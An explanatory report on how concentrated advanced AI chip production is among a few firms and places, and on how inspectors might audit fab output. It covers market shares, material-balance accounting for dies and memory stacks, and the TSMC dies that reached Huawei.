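# Resilience and Auditability of Geographically Concentrated Semiconductor Supply Chains

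## How advanced AI chips are made, and in how few places

The semiconductor supply chain is the sequence of firms and factories that turns a circuit design and a disc of silicon into a working chip. For the most advanced chips, that sequence is long, and several steps depend on very few companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the memory that sits beside the processor in an AI system. Large AI models need these chips in very large numbers, so people who work on AI governance (how governments and others might oversee the technology) are closely interested in where the chips come from.

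Some people see the small number of factories as an asset because an outsider could in principle confirm how many chips left them and who received them, a property called auditability. Others worry about resilience, the ability of supply to continue through a shock or recover before users run short, and about capture, where whoever controls a source of supply uses it for their own ends against those who depend on it. Both groups assume that production is concentrated. It is, but the degree varies considerably from step to step, and the best-known figure for it is out of date.

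### From a design file to a server

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google tensor processing unit (TPU). Engineers at a design firm first create it as a file, combining ready-made circuit blocks with their own work in software that lays out and checks chips with hundreds of billions of transistors (Wong and Plummer, *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*). Three companies hold 74 percent of the market for that software, and Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, according to a survey of concentration across the AI industry by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no chip factory.

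The file goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In the foundry's factory, or fab, machines build up the circuit in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, in some 5,000 steps. The hardest is lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a master plate, the mask, onto a light-sensitive coating. The pattern then guides the etching. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Every EUV machine comes from ASML in Veldhoven, which builds about forty a year at more than $200 million each, according to *The Geography of Compute* on the blog rootnodes. ASML in turn depends on more than 5,000 suppliers for the roughly 100,000 parts in each machine, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a joint report by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the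 American chip industry's trade association.

Manufacturers label each generation of their process, or node, with a number of nanometres (nm). The number once corresponded to a length on the chip but is now a brand name. Wong and Plummer warn that different companies' labels are not directly comparable: Intel's 10 nm process is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm. At the end of 2026, the leading edge, meaning the newest processes in volume production, consists of the 3 nm and 2 nm generations. In the third quarter, TSMC earned 33 percent of its wafer revenue from 3 nm, 8 percent from 2 nm and 28 percent from 5 nm, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AI accelerators are made on both the 5 nm and 3 nm lines. DRAMeXchange, a site of the market research firm TrendForce, attributes the full order books on those lines to demand for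 AI server processors.

TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 5.9 percent and that of China's SMIC at 5.4 percent, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover chips of every generation, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, and count revenue by company, so they include TSMC's plants outside Taiwan. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, uses a wider definition of the market that includes firms making their own chips, and expects TSMC to have 44 percent of it this year. At the leading edge, TSMC's only rivals are Samsung and Intel. Both had 2 nm-class products on sale in the first quarter, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), though one was a phone processor and the other a chip for personal computers.

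When a wafer is finished, test equipment checks whether each die, an individual piece of patterned silicon, works. The share that work is called the yield. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies, which are packaged and tested again. Foundries do some of this themselves and contract out the rest to specialist assembly and test companies. Assembly and testing require far less capital than fabrication (16 percent of revenue versus 34 percent from 2016 to 2019, according to BCG and SIA), and American firms began moving this work abroad in the 1960s.

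For most chips, packaging is a cheap protective shell with electrical contacts, but for an AI accelerator it is closer to a second round of manufacturing. TSMC's main method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the processor dies and several stacks of memory side by side on a slab of silicon with very dense wiring, then mounts the whole on a base that connects to the circuit board. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of the CoWoS market at 90 percent, based on 2025 data. Since CoWoS is TSMC's own trade name, the remaining tenth is presumably comparable work by subcontractors and rivals. According to 张 in *台积电法说会*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that he believed nobody else could. Wei has an interest in making that claim, but TSMC's market share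 is consistent with it.

The memory in those packages is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking ordinary memory dies and wiring them together vertically so that data reaches the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (the shares sum to 101 because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The ranking is unstable, as Samsung had 21 percent a quarter earlier, and the brokerage Bernstein estimates that it passed SK hynix in the third quarter, with sales of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion, according to 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026).

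Finally, contract manufacturers mount the accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers along with central processors, networking and cooling. The large ones, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, are Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries, and a server line is much easier to copy than a fab. Akimitsu's tables don't cover this step or testing. BCG and SIA estimate that manufacturers in greater China, including Taiwan, accounted for more than 60 percent of the world's consumer electronics, smartphones and personal computers, but that figure is at best a rough guide to server assembly.

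### Firms, places and plants

These steps are concentrated in quite different ways. In packaging, one firm has many plants. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists 11 TSMC advanced packaging facilities in six places along Taiwan's western side. A fire in one of them would reduce output somewhat, while a decision by TSMC's management or the government in Taipei could affect all 11.

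The situation with HBM is nearly the reverse. Three independent companies compete, so a customer unhappy with one can go to another, but the two largest work in adjoining South Korean provinces. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, and SK hynix has its production bases in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. Competition between the companies therefore does not protect a buyer against a war on the Korean peninsula. Bernstein built its estimate from the three provinces' export statistics.

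Much of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity is at a single site, Fab 18 in Tainan, which has eight phases (a phase is roughly one factory building with its own production line), four for each generation. Those two generations brought in 61 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Production at 2 nm is more spread out, with plants in Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the south. Tom's Hardware argues that an earthquake or a power failure at one of these sites would leave the other running. That is reasonable for a local accident, but both sites share Taiwan's electricity grid and ports, so the separation would not protect against a blockade.

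Economists usually measure this concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. A market that two firms split 90 to 10 scores 90² + 10² = 8,200, and one split equally among three firms scores about 3,333. Squaring gives larger firms disproportionate weight, so the smaller firm in the 90/10 market adds very little to the score. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for the 90/10 market. American competition authorities treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

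Akimitsu's published scores are close to these examples. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which is 100 points below the 90/10 market because Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms named in the data. HBM scores 4,174, above the score for three equal firms, because SK hynix held about 57 percent of the market in the 2025 data. The newer shares give 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913, so the HBM market has become slightly less concentrated. Design software scores 2,030 and EUV lithography the full 10,000. TrendForce's foundry shares give about 5,320 for the top three firms alone.

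These figures all measure concentration by firm, but the same calculation can be done by place. If practically all of Samsung's and SK hynix's HBM comes from South Korea, the country has 83 percent of the market, and the index by place is at least 83² = 6,889. To someone planning for a war, the memory market therefore looks close to a monopoly, even though it looks moderately competitive to an antitrust lawyer.

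The bigger omission is that the index doesn't measure how quickly anyone could replace a lost supplier, so it can rank markets in the wrong order on that question. EUV lithography has the highest possible score, but if ASML stopped shipping machines, fabs could keep printing wafers with the ones they have for as long as spare parts and servicing lasted. The first effect would be to limit expansion. Packaging scores lower, but losing TSMC's packaging plants would halt most accelerator production almost immediately.

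Leading-edge logic (processor chips, as opposed to memory) is the worst case. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, points out that TSMC, Samsung and Intel could not quickly meet demand for one another's chips. New fabs take two to four years to build, equip and bring to full output. Three equal logic foundries would therefore score a comfortable-looking 3,333 but might behave like three separate monopolies in an emergency. Memory is easier to substitute because it follows common standards, and Wong and Plummer note that device makers often mix chips from different vendors. HBM has lost some of this interchangeability. SK hynix's newest generation, HBM4, reached volume production late after signal problems delayed customer approval, which suggests that even a second source with working factories can need months before its parts are usable.

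### Where "over 90 percent" comes from

The common claim that Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips goes back to Boston Consulting Group data for 2019, in which Taiwan had 92 percent of logic capacity below 10 nm. Statista's *Global semiconductor wafer fabrication capacity by type and location* also reproduced the figure. In 2019, the category "below 10 nm" was almost entirely 7 nm and made up less than 5 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. By late 2026, 7 nm accounted for only 10 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue. The cut-off also excluded Intel's 10 nm process, although it was roughly equivalent to the TSMC 7 nm process that was included.

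Akimitsu's table for July 2026 still gives Taiwan 92 percent of leading-edge fabrication. It cites work from 2021, though a note describes the contents as 2025 market figures. The rootnodes essay, from August 2026, attributes over 90 percent to TSMC rather than to Taiwan as a whole. The "over 78%" in publicity for the book *Taiwan at the Core* (2026) refers to the entire global foundry market, not just the leading edge.

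Later estimates are lower, largely because they use different cut-offs. Hunt looked only at 5 nm. The industry association's figures for 2022, which appear in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead*, use the same 10 nm cut-off and again exclude Intel. TrendForce used a much wider band, 16/14 nm and below, but also gave a separate figure for processes that use EUV machines. Both figures appear in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, and their date comes from TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023). OECD's *The chip landscape* uses the widest band, which includes all logic below 20 nm.

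| Data for | What the estimate counts | Taiwan's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Logic capacity below 10 nm | 92% | Statista, from BCG |
| 2021 | Logic capacity at 5 nm | 85% | Hunt |
| 2022 | Logic production below 10 nm | 69% | Tom's Hardware, from SIA |
| 2023 | Capacity at 16/14 nm and below | 68% | van Gerven, from TrendForce |
| 2023 | Capacity on EUV processes | 80% | van Gerven, from TrendForce |
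| 2025 | Logic capacity below 20 nm | about 45% | Calculated from OECD |

The last row is based on OECD figures, which put Taiwan at 1.55 million wafers a month, the United States at 0.84 million and China at 0.39 million. The OECD counts 48 such fabs worldwide with an average output of 72,000 wafers a month, or about 3.5 million in total, so Taiwan's share is a little under half. The rows do not form a trend. South Korea's share of sub-10 nm logic appears to rise from 8 to 31 percent between 2019 and 2022, which seems too fast to come from new factories alone, so some of the increase is probably reclassification. The OECD also cautions that the commercial databases behind such estimates tend to overstate a fab's capacity at its smallest node.

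Taiwan's share of 3 nm and 2 nm capacity at the end of 2026 can be estimated roughly, though none of these figures covers it. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its 3 nm target to 165,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware infers about 90,000 a month for 2 nm by the end of the year. All of that capacity is in Taiwan, since TSMC's Arizona site will not start 3 nm production until the third quarter of 2027. Intel's newest fab, also in Arizona, can process perhaps 40,000 wafers a month when fully running. Taiwan would then have 255,000 out of 295,000, or 86 percent, but including Samsung's Korean lines would lower that share. The best published figure is still the 80 percent that TrendForce found for EUV processes in 2023, and Taiwan's current share can fairly be described as around or above 80 percent. This is a share of the capacity to process leading-edge logic wafers, whatever products the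 chips go into.

The old claim may happen to be right for AI accelerators, at least if it is about TSMC. TSMC's two rivals have used their newest lines mainly for phone and computer processors, and Wei says that almost every AI company works with TSMC. The claim is weaker if it is about Taiwan, because TSMC's Arizona site already makes chips on a 4 nm process, which is in the same family as 5 nm.

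### Why the factories gathered

Cost is the obvious reason so few companies make the most advanced chips. BCG and SIA estimated in 2021 that building and running an advanced logic or memory fab for ten years took $30 billion to $40 billion. The five largest foundries together invested about $75 billion in the five years to 2019. TSMC alone plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Very few companies sell enough chips to justify such spending, and several have stopped trying to compete at the leading edge, including two large foundries, Taiwan's UMC and the American company GlobalFoundries.

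Intel had the money to compete and still fell behind, so money alone does not explain why so few companies make advanced chips. A new process starts with a poor yield, and engineers raise it by running wafers, finding the defects and adjusting thousands of settings. The company that runs the most wafers learns fastest. Its chips become cheaper, which brings it more customers and more wafers. TSMC is taking this further with 2 nm by starting production in five fab phases within the first year. Each phase produces its own data on defects and tool behaviour, and a shared control system applies corrections made in one phase to the others.

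That loop needed customers, and they came from the separation of chip design from manufacturing. Until the late 1970s, designers drew a chip around the quirks of one company's factory, so the same company had to design and make it. In 1979 Carver Mead and Lynn Conway published simplified design rules that did not depend on a particular factory, and design software based on the idea followed. A firm could now design chips without owning a fab. Taiwan's government put around $100 million into TSMC in 1987, as rootnodes recounts, backing founder Morris Chang's bet that a company that only manufactured chips could serve all such firms at once. A foundry spreads the cost of a plant over many customers and learns from their combined volume. More design firms came to depend on fewer factories.

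Advanced chipmaking is concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea partly because of government policy. BCG and SIA found that a fab in the United States cost 25 to 50 percent more over ten years than one in Asia, and that government incentives accounted for 40 to 70 percent of the gap. Once the plants were built, suppliers and trained engineers gathered around them, which gave companies a reason to build new fabs nearby. Hunt calls this path dependence and expected reversing it to become more expensive. Bringing one leading-edge fab to the United States took $3 billion to $5 billion in subsidies in 2022, and he thought that amount would roughly triple in a decade.

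TSMC's current plans partly fit that expectation. It has committed $265 billion to Arizona, but it is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six elsewhere. TSMC says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to high volume, so most of the plants that will make the leading-edge chips of the early 2030s are already planned, and most of those are in Taiwan.

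## What auditing chip production means, and why few factories should help

Most leading-edge chips will go on coming from a few known sites for years, so inspectors could in principle go to those sites and count them. Production is auditable to the degree that an outsider can answer three questions from evidence, without taking the company's word for it:

1. How many chips did the plant make?
2. Who received them?
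3. Do the chips match their design?

Answering one of these questions does not guarantee an answer to the others. A manufacturer can know exactly how many dies it made and still not know where they went, as TSMC found with the dies that reached Huawei. The question about design matters because many plans for governing AI depend on features inside the chip. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that accelerators log traces of the models they train, so that inspectors could later check the training against agreed rules. That works only if the finished chip contains the logging features the inspectors approved, and counting chips would not reveal whether someone had altered those features at the factory.

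Auditability differs from transparency, which covers only what a company chooses to publish. TSMC reports each quarter how its wafer revenue divides among process generations, but nobody can work out from those figures how many accelerators it made.

Auditing production also differs from monitoring what chips compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) separates checking declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. A production audit helps mainly with undeclared uses, because it gives inspectors a list of the chips that should exist, so they can search for any that are missing. The list does not show whether a given chip is training a cyberweapon or recommending films.

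### The argument and its premises

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their owners can shut other people out, and anyone with access can count them. Data, algorithms and talent do worse on most of these points. Sastry and colleagues add that a concentrated supply chain strengthens all three advantages. Applied to factories, the argument needs five premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

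1. Every relevant chip passes through a few sites.
2. No secret site can replace them.
3. The sites admit inspectors.
4. The inspectors' counts are accurate enough.
5. A discrepancy leads to action.

Good evidence supports the claim that few sites make advanced chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nm or below. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants supported.

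Auditing a few factories may not cover every relevant chip. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's own emerging supply chain makes some notable AI chips. Sastry and colleagues see nothing that rules out training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, though it would be less efficient. A factory audit would also miss chips sold before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks it is considerably easier to track new production than to find chips that have already spread. These older chips will matter less over time, though, because AI chips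 have a useful life of only a few years.

Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build a secret fab that made untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that this is true now and will be for the next few years. A government that wanted a secret leading-edge fab would need EUV machines from ASML, or would lose a lot of efficiency without them, so Shavit suggests tracking where lithography equipment goes. But if dangerous models come to need less computing power, simpler chips that a smaller plant could make would also matter. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also worry that highly capable AI systems could help someone develop another way of making chips.

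Nuclear history is the main reason to take secret sites seriously. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest systems for detecting violations of nuclear treaties. An earlier International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system focused on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In the 1990s, the IAEA responded by checking whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Chip inspectors would start from a better position because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, whereas Sastry and colleagues report between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control.

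Whether the sites would admit inspectors is a political question, and less has been written about it. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs, including inventory audits, as highly feasible within a year, but they assume worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. There are precedents for intrusive access. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for its fabs.

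However, Barnett warns that major powers may find intrusive verification unacceptable, especially at sensitive sites. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis and admit that these may limit verification before any technical constraint does. The commercial problem seems real for a foundry, because an inspector who counts TSMC's dies by product learns how much Nvidia and each of its competitors are about to sell. Concentration helps because inspectors need permission from very few governments, but it also means that a single refusal would exclude most of the world's output from the audit.

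Shavit expects counting chips to be fairly easy once inspectors can watch the production lines. Sastry and colleagues think fabs are unlikely in practice to under-report their output, and suggest that instruments on the machines and checks on material purchases could expose a fab that did. The obvious objection is yield, since inspectors can know how many wafers went in without knowing how many working chips came out. The worked example below supplies the numbers needed to judge how much this matters.

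The remaining step is enforcement. Barnett thinks leaders might be unwilling to commit to it, though he expects that any leader worried enough to restrain AI at home would probably follow through abroad. It is also unclear whether anyone would penalise a plant they could not do without.

### From wafer to installed chip

The published proposals take roughly the same approach to the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that every chip factory report its production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body, which would check the reports through regular and surprise audits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds surveillance for new factories under construction and controls on inputs such as EUV machines and silicon wafers.

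Inside the fab, inspectors would use continuous video of the key machines, instruments on the production equipment, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Many of these methods come from arms control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stay at the gates of certain former missile plants and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Gate inspections would be harder for chips because a large processor die is about the size of a postage stamp, so guards would have to search people and parcels as well as vehicles.

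Finished wafers then leave the fab to be cut, packaged and tested. Shavit considered this a weak point because the plants that do this work are less concentrated than fabs. He proposed a chain of custody, in which every holder signs for the wafers or dies and the most recent holder is responsible for any that go missing. For AI accelerators the problem is smaller than he feared, because TSMC does most of the advanced packaging itself, but it remains for the testing and assembly that TSMC contracts out.

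Scher and colleagues propose the most complete scheme, which tracks AI chips from the fabrication of the processor dies and HBM through testing, packaging and server assembly to installation in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The agreement's governing council could also cap annual AI chip production. They aim to halt progress towards superintelligence, which is far more than most governments want, but a government could use the same tracking steps just to enforce export controls.

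Sastry and colleagues propose adding a unique physical identifier to each chip during production, though they call it an open question how to do this cheaply without damaging the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, which turns small, random differences between individual chips into a fingerprint. When a chip is sold, its identifier would go into a directory under the owner's name, and the owner would update the entry whenever the chip is transferred or breaks. Inspectors would visit data centres and check a random sample of chips against the directory.

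Scher and colleagues propose that owners keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that went on sale in 2022) in a declared facility. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction. Without this rule, an owner could report a few thousand working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

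Checking that chips match their design takes different skills, and of the three audit questions it has the least developed answer. A finished accelerator is easy to tell from a phone chip by its large HBM capacity and its circuits for multiplying matrices. A bare die has no memory attached yet, so inspectors in a fab would need to compare it with the approved design. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country should review the designs under strict security, then pick finished chips at random and confirm that they match the designs. Shavit would like chip designers to use open-source security components, so that parties who distrust the designer could look for hidden weaknesses themselves, but he does not solve the full problem of sabotage in the supply chain.

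Auditing factories is a lot of trouble, but the figures in Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that an inspectorate should not skip them and search only for data centres. Epoch could identify the owners of 78 percent of frontier AI chips from public information, but its search for large data centres located facilities holding only 15 percent of them. Epoch was looking only for the largest and most visible sites, so a determined search would find more. However, a hidden data centre can look like any other building, while new chips all come from factories whose locations are known.

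### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way of checking whether anything has gone missing from a plant. They treat the plant as an account, in which everything that entered must turn up in stock, in shipments or in waste. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Energy gives the formula for what it calls material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the books, and PE is the amount the inspectors find.

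Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.2 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.8 kg.

Whether 0.8 kg is alarming depends on the material the plant handles. If the plant stores sealed, numbered items, such as fuel rods, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure means a mistake or a theft. If it handles powders and liquids, some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly off, so inspectors expect a non-zero figure. They combine the errors in the four terms to estimate how large a gap could arise by accident. With independent errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 kg, the combined error is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.5 kg. A gap of 0.8 kg is roughly one and a half times the combined error, which would justify another look but would not prove that anything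 was taken.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The possible loss in the example above is far below that. But a plant that processed 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1 percent would have 80 kg in doubt, or ten significant quantities, even if every employee was honest. Large plants are harder to audit in this respect because the same percentage error amounts to more material.

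### A chip plant's balance for one quarter

The same account works for dies:

dies unaccounted for = (opening stock + dies started) − (dies shipped + dies scrapped + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts 1,000,000 dies in a quarter, with no change in its stocks. It declares a yield of 70 percent and reports 700,000 good dies shipped and 300,000 bad ones scrapped, so its account balances. If the true yield was 71 percent, the plant made 710,000 good dies. It could have shipped 700,000 to declared customers, recorded the other 10,000 as scrap and sent them elsewhere, and the account would still balance. Inspectors who can confirm the yield only to within one percentage point cannot tell these two cases apart, so they cannot rule out the diversion of 10,000 dies.

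The plant's bills would not be enough to verify how many working chips it made. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026), a paper on planning chips from design to fabrication, models cost and water use as depending only on the number of wafers processed, and yield as the only random element. If that is right, inspectors could use purchases of water and materials to detect extra wafers, but not false reports of how many dies on each wafer worked. Past yields are also an imperfect guide, because engineers keep improving the yield.

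Ten thousand dies would make 5,000 accelerators with two dies each. An H100 has one large processor die, so if a newer two-die accelerator does the work of at least two H100s, the missing chips would equal at least 10,000 H100s. That is about the smallest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 16 H100s would take two years to reach. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach it in a little over a day. For an agreement that strict, an uncertainty of one percentage point in one plant's yield over one quarter would be far too large.

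Dies can be counted individually, unlike powder, so inspectors don't need to rely on yield if they can count the scrap. They can start by giving every die a number before anyone tests it. The number could combine the wafer's identifying mark with the die's position on the wafer. Each of the 1,000,000 dies must then end up in a registered accelerator, in stock or on a scrap certificate. Numbering also lets inspectors check the records against any stray chips they find. A single accelerator containing an unregistered die, or a die that the plant had certified as scrap, is evidence that the records are false.

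Numbers alone would not stop a plant from certifying dies as scrap and keeping them, so inspectors would also have to witness the scrapping. The dishonest plant in the example has only 290,000 bad dies to show them, which is 10,000 too few. It could add blank silicon or rejects from an earlier quarter, but their markings would be wrong. One die in thirty would then be a substitute, and inspectors examining 100 at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). With a sample of 3,000, they would have a 95 percent chance of catching a plant that had swapped only 300. They would also have to see the dies destroyed, because a die with a few faulty circuits may still be usable if those circuits are switched off.

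Counting memory stacks gives inspectors a check that does not depend on the logic plant's records. At eight stacks each, the 5,000 hidden accelerators would need 40,000 stacks of HBM, which other companies make, mostly in another country. The 350,000 declared accelerators would use 2.8 million stacks, so the hidden ones would raise demand by 1.4 percent. Inspectors would notice the increase only if their error in accounting for memory were smaller than that. This is hard to achieve because a package that fails in assembly can ruin eight good stacks, and a dishonest packaging plant could report failures that never happened. If inspectors watched failed packages being scrapped and this cut the error to 0.2 percent, 5,600 stacks would still be in doubt, enough for 700 accelerators. A cheat could build more than 700 by using fewer stacks in each and accepting worse performance.

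| Check | Left in doubt each quarter | Equivalent in accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Yield confirmed to within one percentage point | 10,000 dies | 5,000 |
| Memory stacks accounted for to within 0.2 percent | 5,600 stacks | 700 |
| All scrap counted, and 3,000 scrapped dies examined at random | about 300 dies | 150 |

The accuracies in the table are illustrative, and a real fab would be messier because wafers break halfway through production and engineers use others for experiments. But the example suggests that the premise about accurate counts can hold, provided inspectors have access to the scrap and the memory makers as well as the declared output.

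Concentrating production in a few factories does not directly reduce this error. One percentage point of 1,000,000 dies is 10,000 dies, whether they come from one plant or from ten under the same dishonest owner. But concentration makes the remedy cheaper, because a few permanent teams could watch all the scrapping and count all the memory.

### Where uranium is a poor guide

Chips are easier to account for than uranium because inspectors can count and number them, but they are harder to detect and verify. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot detect them at a port as they can nuclear material. Much of nuclear inspection depends on identifying a material's exact composition from its radiation, and no comparable instrument can show from outside the package whether a chip follows its approved design.

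The comparison to uranium is also flawed because a chip does the processing, which makes it more like a centrifuge than the material being enriched. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for years, and a diverted accelerator can likewise train one model after another. People can also copy a trained model, which Sastry and colleagues regard as a serious limit on the analogy. Anyone who obtains a copy can skip the large cluster that produced it, whereas a bomb design still has to be combined with uranium, so even a perfect count of chips would not help against copying.

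Finally, physics does not set a significant quantity for chips. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from one decade to the next, but Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, in a little over three years 150 accelerators could do what takes 5,000 today, and the most accurate audit in the table would then leave as much capability in doubt as the least accurate one does now.

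## What factory checks have missed

In what is probably the largest leak of AI chips so far, TSMC made at least two million processor dies for a customer it had on file and shipped them as ordered. The dies turned up in AI accelerators made by Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules barred TSMC from supplying. A material balance at the plant would have shown no missing dies, because every die went to the customer on the invoice.

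### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American sanctions. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's latest AI chip, and found a TSMC die inside, which earlier reports had credited to the Chinese foundry SMIC. TSMC told the US Commerce Department about the die and said it had also received a suspicious order for something resembling the same processor, according to Li in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

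The matching order came from Sophgo, a Chinese design firm with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining equipment. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, Sophgo replied that it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report meant to clear itself.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* gives a higher estimate of nearly 3 million, from Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation. TSMC must know the exact number, since it billed for the dies, but the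 outside estimates differ by about a million. This suggests that the plant was hard to audit even for the number of dies it made, which should have been the easiest thing to check.

It is less clear how much TSMC knew about its customer. It had Sophgo's name, the size of the orders and the layout it was printing. It apparently did not know whom Sophgo was buying for, and it told shareholders in its annual report for 2024 that a foundry has limited knowledge of who ends up using its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave this some support in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file. Even if it can analyse the file, it is hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. And if another company packages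 the chip, the foundry may never see the finished product.

The official guidance did not help much either. Under American rules from October 2023, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies in Huawei's later 910C, many of which reportedly came from TSMC, are about 665 square millimetres each. Nvidia's A100, made on the same generation of TSMC process, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, Huawei's die would have about 54 × 665/826 ≈ 43 billion transistors, too few to trigger the warning. The bureau later conceded that chips below the 50 billion mark could exceed its performance limits.

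That is a partial excuse at best. Few products need a die of 665 square millimetres, and mining chips are tiny. Sophgo also designed AI and server processors, so an order for a large die was not absurd, but a foundry might be expected to ask about it.

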